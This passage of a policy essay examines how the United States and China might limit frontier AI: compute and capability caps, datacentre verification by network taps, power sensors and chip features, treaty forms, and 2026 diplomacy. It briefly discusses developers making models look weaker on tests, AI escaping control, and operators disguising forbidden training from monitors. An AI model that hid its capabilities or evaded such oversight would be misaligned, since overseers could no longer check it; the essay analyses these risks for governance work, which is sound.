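But somebody would have to measure those abilities, and a developer might have good reason to make its AI look weaker than it is. Finke notes that nobody has specified capability levels that would withstand this kind of cheating. Testing is also getting harder as AI improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found this for the abilities that matter most to automated AI research. A capability test also can't detect a violation until the system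 exists. If the danger is that an AI will escape or be stolen, the limit has to take effect earlier, and compute and perplexity are easier to check during training.

A workable agreement would probably combine these measures, using a cap on compute to limit the largest projects, perplexity to catch more efficient training, and capability tests to catch what both had missed. A developer could still cheat on any one of them, but would find it harder to cheat on all three without inspectors noticing a mismatch. For example, a model with poor perplexity but excellent test scores would prompt an investigation. However, each added measure would take time to negotiate, and negotiators working on a limited first agreement might not have that time.

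### Who changes the limits, and how states leave

The superpowers eventually corrected their mistake over MIRVs. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to allow each side 1,320 launchers with MIRVs. SALT II, signed in 1979, got around the difficulty of seeing inside missiles by counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them, but the Senate never approved the treaty. The 1991 START treaty limited warheads on long-range missiles and bombers nineteen years after SALT I, and AI rivals could not wait that long for each correction.

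A standing commission could revise limits faster than a new round of negotiations could. Finke proposes an agreement that restricts AI from the start and lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. Finke models the agreement on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures they needed. Unlike Finke's agreement, the convention imposed no restrictions in the meantime.

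The commission would need the power to tighten limits as well as relax them. Finke imagines the permitted compute rising over time, but even if it stayed fixed, effective compute would grow about 240-fold over the five years at the older rate of algorithmic improvement. If lowering the cap requires a unanimous vote, any member that benefits from new algorithms can block the change, and the agreement will weaken even if everyone complies with it. A cap that falls automatically unless everyone votes to stop it would keep the restraint in place during a deadlock, but states would find it harder to accept.

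Governments are also more willing to accept strict limits if they can leave. Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, as the ABM Treaty did, but with four months' notice instead of six. The shorter notice is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest a frontier datacentre has been built so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could resume work before the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 agreements.

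That reasoning addresses the threat from outsiders better than the threat members pose to one another. Six months' notice worked for missile defences because a country that left the ABM Treaty still needed years to build them. A leading AI state would already have its datacentres and perhaps a stock of unused algorithms, so it could prepare during the notice period and start training the day it ended. If takeoff lasted a year, its rivals would by then have had a third of that time to respond. A longer notice period would give them more time, but it would also hold members back if an outsider began to catch up. The choice depends on whether a member is more likely to break away or an outsider to catch up. A falling cap or a limit on research would ease the dilemma by leaving a departing state with less to exploit.

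## How quickly verification could be ready

Compute caps, perplexity limits and capability tests only work if each side can find out what happens inside the other's datacentres. The SALT negotiators avoided a similar problem by limiting launchers that spy satellites could already count. Inspectors began visiting American and Soviet missile sites only under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, fifteen years after SALT I. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with eventually making that treaty possible.

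AI rivals in a hurry would also have to start with verification tools that already exist, because limits that depend on a new tool can't take effect until it is ready.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's reports of how it used its chips are true and that the models it reports comply with the rules. They must also confirm that known datacentres are doing no unreported work and that nobody is hiding a datacentre. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

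| Approach | When it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Now | Outsiders can't easily check its findings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Now, with little preparation | The few people who know of a violation may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Now, with little preparation | Some people lie well |
| Taps on datacentre network cables | One to two years, by proponents' estimates | Inspectors need a secure way to analyse the traffic |
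| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | One to two years, by proponents' estimates | An operator might disguise forbidden work |
| Security features built into chips | Several years | States must trust the manufacturer |

### What governments could use immediately

Compute is another source of evidence available now, besides spies and insiders. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it is physically detectable. Satellites can find large datacentres, power use gives a rough idea of their size, and sales records show where chips went. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 essay *Introducing Plan A* discusses an AI Futures Project plan for joint US–Chinese regulation of AI. It reports that the project's forecasters think the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

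Finding the chips doesn't reveal how they are being used. From outside, a datacentre training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues therefore think rules about the computations inside datacentres can't be verified today. An engineer at a datacentre could report a violation, but a government determined to cheat would let very few engineers know about it.

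### Monitoring existing datacentres

In the June 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI presents a system design for datacentres whose owners and inspectors don't trust each other. It starts with taps on the network cables. The taps record the traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the hash, and the operator keeps the data.

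Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into a secure, isolated computer facility, which repeats the work and reports to the inspectors only whether that work followed the rules. If the operator substituted harmless data, the hash would be wrong. Repeating the work would also expose secret training disguised as an ordinary customer's request, because the result would be different.

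Random checks can be sparse and still catch a large violation, because it involves many separate jobs. If inspectors check a fraction *s* of all jobs and a cheater needs *n* forbidden ones, the chance that they miss all of them is (1 − *s*)^*n*. If they check one job in 100,000, they have a less than 1 per cent chance of missing a violation involving 500,000 jobs, but a 99 per cent chance of missing one involving 1,000. The rules therefore have to make small violations harmless.

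The calculation assumes that the taps catch all the traffic and that repeating a job gives the same answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information between the datacentre and the outside world. The design also needs guards or cameras to watch who enters the datacentre and what equipment they touch. Repeating a job exactly is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. At a May 2026 meeting, researchers presented a prototype that deals with this problem (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

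Sensors could provide a separate check. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator tried to hide training by alternating it with ordinary work, the program caught all 188 attempts, with a median delay of three seconds.

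The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a precise rate, but at that rate a datacentre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour unless inspectors found a way to combine the signals. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating. Kimpson's method can also fail unnoticed, because an operator who secretly runs training while inspectors record the "permitted" work can make later training look normal.

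Cryptography might eventually replace some of this equipment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Producing a proof used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response, but researchers have been narrowing the gap.

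### Security features in new chips

A chip could instead keep its own record of what it has done. Baker and colleagues think this might ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. Some chips already have a version of this feature, which can prove to an outsider that the expected program is running unaltered. But the outsider has to trust whoever designed the chip and manages its secret keys. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American chipmaker, and the same is true of an American inspector dealing with a Chinese chipmaker.

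New hardware designs could be easier to inspect, but Cankaya notes that AI hardware takes years to arrive and that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden sabotage. States might also have to replace the insecure chips they already own. This approach is therefore unlikely to help if time is short.

### Why the estimates differ

The AI Futures Project's estimate of one to two years is for getting the monitoring technology ready. It assumes that both governments want the system, move their chips to licensed datacentres and admit each other's auditors. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay that reports the estimate is by a contributor to the plan who has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, so it is well informed but not neutral. Cankaya's working paper sets a design goal of installation in weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already sell, and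 invites other experts to find its mistakes.

Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They think rules for datacentres could become verifiable after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "a few years". They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many small datacentres, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. An agreement limited to large civilian datacentres might be ready sooner.

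Baker and colleagues give no date for when verification could be ready. They expect that a determined state could evade the devices and chip features until researchers make substantial progress. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that anyone has shown how to monitor AI chips without revealing other secrets to a hostile state. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey published on 1 December, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy.

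These differences matter a great deal if time is short. Christiano's forecast implied a median window of about sixteen months from November 2026. If full-scale work on verification tools began then, and its length were as uncertain as Guest thought the length of a negotiation would be, tools with a median development time of one year would have a 64 per cent chance of being ready in time. The chance would be 31 per cent with a median of two years and 5 per cent with a median of five. The work could go on during negotiations, so the earliest date for verified restraint would depend on whichever finished later. Governments might then need more time to trust the results. Washington took eight years to accept that satellites could verify a missile agreement.

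### What exists by late 2026

These estimates count time only from when the work is funded. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories said the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had discussed such tools with the White House.

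Small teams have started building verification equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot by the engineering firm Amodo that combines network taps with repeated computation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on working racks inside a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute attacks the equipment without showing Lucid the test plan beforehand. The two sides agreed in advance on how to publish the results, including failures.

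Funding comes largely from philanthropy. The May workshop drew over a hundred researchers and engineers, and its organisers offered quick research grants. The funder Coefficient Giving was also running an incubator for people who wanted to start new organisations. Larger projects are still proposals. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government and industry to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable datacentre, and two federal science agencies to set up research programmes. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by a researcher in the field, says the problem still gets far too little attention.

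On 24 November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on claims that each country could check. They say it will take further research and testing to find arrangements both governments would accept. Going from one rack to a whole datacentre full of hostile experts could reveal problems that haven't appeared in any pilot, so the one-to-two-year estimate looks optimistic at the current level of effort.

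### What an agreement could limit first

Weak verification is safe enough when a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide. A freeze on building large datacentres meets this condition fairly well, since construction takes months and satellites can see it. A rule that lets a datacentre run existing models but not train new ones does not meet it, because nobody outside can tell whether the datacentre is running models or training them.

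Chips that governments fail to find limit what any first agreement can achieve. Suppose the largest training runs use a tenth of a country's chips for 100 days. A hidden 1.5 per cent of the chips could complete a run of that size in about 22 months, or about 12 if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that share of chips would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, which would take far more than one training run. A first agreement could therefore tolerate some hidden chips if it aimed to prevent a breakout, but not if it aimed to stop every large model.

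Governments could start with loose limits and tighten them as verification improves. They might first freeze the number of chips in large datacentres, using sales records, satellites and power data to check compliance. Once inspectors had installed taps, the agreement could restrict some datacentres to running approved models. Once inspectors could also check training, the agreement could cap individual training runs and require tests of the finished models.

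The alternative is to start with strict limits and relax them later. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting datacentres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better tools would let the datacentres reopen. This would give more protection in a short window. But it would cut off customers who use AI for harmless work, and a government would need to be very frightened to accept that.

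On either path, checks on running models would probably come before checks on training. The AI Futures Project recommends this order, according to Lui (2026), but Lui warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the effort into the easier task. Checking training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

Companies could begin with disclosure before any treaty exists. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the share that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They admit their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute,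 a company that reported 20 per cent might be using 26 per cent, almost a third more. That accuracy might be enough for a gradual slowdown, but a strict pause would need better evidence.

### Warning in time, and wanting a warning

A check is of little use if it discovers a forbidden model only after the developer has trained and copied it. This is a serious problem for designs that store evidence and audit it later. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed on in advance. Kimpson's sensor took three seconds to detect hidden training, but governments would still have to rule out a fault and decide how to respond.

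Better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley points out that records of chip use might reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country could mobilise its computers. A state that fears such spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival more uncertain and gives opponents of the deal a reason to demand more intrusive checks. During the test-ban talks, some American opponents stressed that the Soviets might muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity. This was a real way to hide a test, but experts could not settle how much remaining risk a government should accept. Cankaya's hashes and isolated computers are meant to protect secrets, though the security services of both countries would have to trust them.

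Daley also warns that verification can't create an interest in restraint, while Harack and colleagues say that it can turn a deadlock into a compromise. Both claims can be true, depending on what each state expects from a race. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, an open race at 1 and successful cheating at 4. If its rival catches it cheating in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. If the probability of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q*, so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one third, and even imperfect verification could make the agreement hold.

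But a state that expects to win might value the race at 3.5, and it would then refuse restraint worth 3 even if inspectors were certain to catch every violation. The United States could be in this position. Daley suggests a more modest bargain in which each side declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but the runs are not limited. Two states that both feared a surprise might accept this, but a leading state confident of a lasting advantage would not. A credible threat of sabotage could make the race worth less than 3 to the leading state, and the two sides would then have an agreement to verify.

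## Executive agreements and ratified treaties

Two governments that want a limit and can verify compliance still have to put their promises into a legal form. An American president can choose among five forms, which differ in how quickly they can be concluded and how well they survive a change of president.

| Form | Who approves it in the US | Example | Time to take effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
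| Treaty under Article II of the Constitution | Two-thirds of the senators voting | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 4 months | The US withdrew after 30 years |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | 4 months | Ran its five years |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Hotline agreement, 1963 | At signature | Still in use, with newer equipment |
| Non-binding political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 6 months | The US left in under 3 years |
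| Parallel unilateral steps | The president | Nuclear reductions of 1991 | 8 days until the Soviet reply | Largely carried out, never verified |

Treaties, agreements approved by Congress and sole executive agreements all bind the United States under international law. A political commitment only states what each government intends to do, so breaking it may have serious consequences but isn't illegal. Parallel steps don't need a common text, because each government announces its own steps.

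Senate approval doesn't stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that he was ending the ABM Treaty, without asking the Senate, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Treaties are more durable than executive agreements mostly for political reasons. An agreement that wins two-thirds of the Senate usually has supporters in both parties, and the next president is less likely to campaign against it.

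### What Congress reserved for itself

A 1961 law restricts the use of quicker alternatives to treaties for arms control. Under section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the United States could take on an obligation to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments only through a treaty or further legislation by Congress. The current version, now section 303, applies only to obligations to reduce or limit them "in a militarily significant manner". Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to Congress because of the original rule, even though the agreement was not a treaty.

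The rule probably doesn't cover a cap on training runs at private companies. The Act defines arms control but not armaments, and a commercial datacentre isn't an armament in the ordinary sense. A binding promise to keep AI out of some military decisions would be different, because it would limit how American forces fight. A cap on all frontier AI, including models the Pentagon uses, is harder to classify. If an administration had told the public that superintelligence would decide the next war, it would have difficulty arguing to Congress that limiting it had no military significance.

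Presidents have ways around the rule. It covers only actions that "obligate" the United States, so a president could make a political commitment instead. A president could also argue that a statute can't restrict powers the Constitution gives him directly. Courts tend to avoid such disputes. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress itself would have to defend the rule, by withholding money or refusing to pass the laws an agreement needed.

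### How long approval takes

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August 1972, ten weeks after the Moscow summit. The Interim Agreement needed only simple majorities, yet it took longer. Senator Henry Jackson objected that it allowed the Soviets more missiles. He won an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. Nixon signed the joint resolution on 30 September, and both agreements took effect on 3 October. Approving both took four months, and Jackson's amendment constrained the next negotiators.

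| Agreement | Formal talks | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| SALT II (1979) | 6 years 7 months | Never |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 6 years, with a long break | 6 months |
| START (1991) | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months |
| New START (2010) | 11 months | 10 months |

Negotiation took longer than approval in every case where the agreement entered into force. START's wait was long mostly because the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. But New START, whose negotiators could build on START, took almost as long to approve as to negotiate. Approval takes up a bigger share of the total time as negotiators get faster.

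Approval time matters if little time is left. On Christiano's forecast, adding six months for approval lowers a one-year negotiation's chance of finishing in time from 64 per cent to about 45 per cent, but a four-year negotiation's chance only from 9 to 7 per cent.

The SALT negotiators avoided this problem. In May 1972 the two delegations recorded an understanding that neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit once in force, starting from the day of signature. The limits therefore applied during the four months that Congress debated them. An AI agreement could include the same kind of standstill if each government had the power to keep it. But the standstill would not get inspectors into a datacentre if they needed a new law to enter.

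A signed treaty can also fail to win ratification. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The Senate never held it. Each government said it would still observe the limits as long as the other did. Reagan had attacked the treaty as a candidate, but as president he kept to its main limits for years while accusing the Soviets of violating parts of it. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of its limits by deploying another bomber equipped with cruise missiles.

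An unratified treaty thus restrained the two largest arsenals for more than seven years, much longer than the window many AI forecasters now expect. Satellites could check most of SALT II's terms, so neither side had to admit inspectors, and each had reason to fear what the other would build without the treaty. SALT II shows that restraint can work without ratification, but the text still took six and a half years to negotiate.

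### Agreements that skipped Congress

Two speeches in 1991 led to the fastest large cut in nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from surface ships and attack submarines, and he invited the Soviets to do the same. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who would control Soviet warheads if the country fell apart. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures. In July 1992 Bush reported that the American withdrawals were complete.

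Neither side agreed to inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its pledges, and outsiders could not verify whether it had. Bush could accept this uncertainty because the weapons had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed, so he would have wanted to remove many of them whatever Moscow did. The weapons also belonged to his own government, so he could order soldiers to remove them. No president can give a similar order to the engineers at a private AI company.

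The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 is harder to reconcile with a rule that quickly made agreements have weak verification. Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to its nuclear sites in return for sanctions relief. The State Department described the deal as unsigned political commitments. Yet its verification was among the most intrusive any country had accepted and was operating within six months.

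Inspections under the Iran nuclear deal started quickly because of conditions that AI rivals lack. The IAEA already existed and had inspectors in Iran under a binding safeguards agreement. Only Iran had to open its sites, while the United States had to lift sanctions, which its president could do under existing laws. Because the deal was not a ratified treaty, it was also easy to leave. Donald Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, less than three years after it was concluded, although the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

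### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The 2026 understandings between the United States and China are vaguer than any of these. The White House published a fact sheet on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

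China announced the same two measures but did not use the new name. *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents". It calls the November meeting the "next round", probably because AI had already come up in the trade talks before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China Daily, describes those talks.

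The difference in names may be harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But under the stricter definition that Hendrycks and his co-authors use, an SI incident has never happened, and the channel would not have covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. A binding agreement would need a definition that both governments accept.

The September measures would probably not count as a binding agreement even if both leaders wanted one. Under State Department rules, vague undertakings with no objective test of performance are not normally international agreements. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. By 17 November, nearly eight weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'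 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 hotline agreement was also quick and modest, but its annex listed the cable route and the equipment at each end, and the link was working ten weeks after signature.

If details are missing, the channel could be dangerous as well as useless. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that unless governments share criteria for an alert and an understanding of how to respond, one might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

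玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the incident mechanism could not remain a verbal promise. It wanted the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what would happen if one of them failed to report. A Chinese official involved in the talks told the account that time had been very short in September and that both sides planned to discuss specifics in November.

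The American agenda overlapped with this only in part. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already said, as quoted by Stan, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was ruling out something like an inspectorate with the power to visit American datacentres.

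The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent made the understanding on military AI public the next day on CNBC. Eight days later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

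Bessent's account leaves its scope uncertain. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first version would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile. Armies could comply with the second by having an officer approve a plan that AI had drawn up, but a rival could not tell from outside whether the officer had thought about the plan before approving it.

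Neither summit seems to have produced a jointly signed text on AI. The leaders could produce a joint text when they chose to, since they released a short statement with Vladimir Putin on 19 November that covered nuclear risks, according to Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026). On the public evidence, the AI understandings are political commitments that bind neither country, and Congress has approved none of them.

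It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. A week later, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it happened. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may be counting the discussion in Shenzhen as that round.

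Trump and Xi will have to divide their attention between AI and trade when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade war truce expires on 10 January 2027, and they have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

These understandings may still be worth having. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that American and Chinese officials can keep a dialogue going when they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both get something they want. CBS News reported that the September summit also committed the two countries to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might help if an AI incident looked like an attack. But officials who meet twice a year to compare testing methods are not negotiating a limit,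 so the time since September does not count toward a negotiation like SALT, which took thirty months.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a more detailed text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unlike the understandings between Trump and Xi, the Paris Call has signatures from companies that own leading AI models. But the United States and China did not sign, so it restrains neither rival. Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, did not sign either.

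### Inspectors in private datacentres

A president's promise to another government doesn't by itself change what an American company must do. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not, on his own authority, make an international obligation enforceable in American courts when the underlying treaty did not. A president who wanted to open a private datacentre to foreign inspectors would need the owner's consent or a law authorising the inspection.

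The Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspections of private chemical plants, shows how long it can take to put a ratified treaty into practice. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in May 2000, three years after ratification. The law let officials seek a warrant if an owner refused entry. It also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and banned inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Other countries could demand the same exceptions, which weakened the checks for everyone.

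Access can come much faster when the owner depends on the government. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect on 1 June 1988, and the next month Soviet inspectors began a permanent watch outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private firm Hercules. Hercules made missiles for the Pentagon, so it had little reason to refuse. AI companies might also consent, particularly if they had asked for an agreement. Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company although no law required it. Anthropic would worry far more about Chinese inspectors, and American export rules would restrict what they could see, although the president could relax many of those rules.

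Approval would be simpler in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The committee usually meets every two months and does not defy the Communist Party's leaders, so formal approval would be unlikely to hold up an agreement that Xi wanted. But China can still withhold ratification. It signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it.

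Xi would have to consider how long an American promise would last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, ten months after Christiano's median window would close. If powerful AI arrives that soon, an executive agreement needs to last only through Trump's term, though he has already abandoned the Iran deal and, within eight weeks, changed his public position on superintelligence. If AI takes until the 2030s, the agreement would have to outlast his presidency, and it would be worth taking months to win the Senate's support for a treaty.

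Quick forms of agreement suit a limit that a president can carry out alone and a rival can check from outside. A freeze on building large datacentres is one example, if existing laws let the president stop private construction. Quick forms suit inspections much less well, because inspectors would need a new law from Congress. A president could sign an executive agreement with an immediate standstill and ask Congress for that law at the same time. The standstill would hold for as long as satellites and sales records were good enough to check it. Congress could save more time by passing the inspection law in advance, but its members would have to vote to admit Chinese inspectors to American datacentres before they knew what China would offer in return.

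## Agreements prepared before they are needed

If Congress passed an inspection law in advance, it would be preparing for an agreement that might never come. Negotiators can also prepare the agreement itself before governments are ready to adopt it. They can work out the text, the limits, the event that brings the limits into force and the institution that will administer them, so that less remains to be done when governments are ready.

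Some prepared agreements are drafts that bind nobody until governments decide to use them. The Western draft of a limited test ban, for instance, went unused for eleven months before the Moscow talks of July 1963.

A conditional commitment binds its parties from the start but takes effect only if a stated event occurs. The UN Security Council attached one, which diplomats called "snapback", to the Iran nuclear deal. If a party to the deal reported serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

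A framework treaty sets goals and procedures first and adds limits later. The Montreal Protocol added limits to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer after two and a half years. The Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, added limits to the 1992 climate convention after five and a half years.

### Syria in September 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. President Obama blamed the Syrian government and threatened to attack it. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Syria could avoid a strike by handing over all its chemical weapons within a week, but that it wasn't going to. Russia, Syria's ally, took up the idea the same day. Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, met in Geneva on 12 September and announced a disarmament plan on the 14th.

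They could work that fast because the Chemical Weapons Convention already defined a chemical weapon and set out what states must declare and how inspectors would check it. Diplomats had spent more than a decade negotiating the convention before it opened for signature in 1993. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had operated since 1997. Syria applied to join on the day Kerry and Lavrov announced their plan, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 22 days after Kerry's remark. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country the following June.

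Syria's declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Most of the OPCW's questions about the declaration were still open when that government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW said more than a hundred other sites might have been involved in the weapons programme. Removing 1,300 tonnes was still worth doing, but the speed of the deal did not help reveal what Syria had hidden.

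Syria is also an easier case than AI. American and Russian officials had been discussing Syria's stockpile since the year before, and Syria accepted their plan under threat of attack. The United States and Russia gave up no weapons under the plan, whereas an AI agreement would require the United States and China to limit themselves. They also have no existing AI convention or inspectorate to use.

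If preparation cut the median negotiating time for an AI agreement to three months, the talks would have a 98 per cent chance of finishing within the window on Christiano's forecast, compared with 9 per cent at Guest's pace of four years. But if the two governments have only a 40 per cent chance of negotiating seriously, as Guest estimated, the chance of finishing in time falls from 98 to 39 per cent. Preparation could nearly remove the problem of slow talks, if monitoring tools were ready too, but it would do much less to make governments willing to negotiate.

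### Three proposals for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of the models, their security and how the company is run. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

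The paper found that earlier proposals would begin oversight at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. It also listed the countries that had safety institutes or something similar, and China was not among them. A treaty that relied on this network would need a Chinese member, and Washington and Beijing would have to trust each other's findings.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI produced a complete draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful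 states could join, and the halt might last decades.

Only political will would trigger the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues want it ready for when leaders decide to act, and they describe how governments could build up to it in stages. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that under a deal between only the United States and China, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

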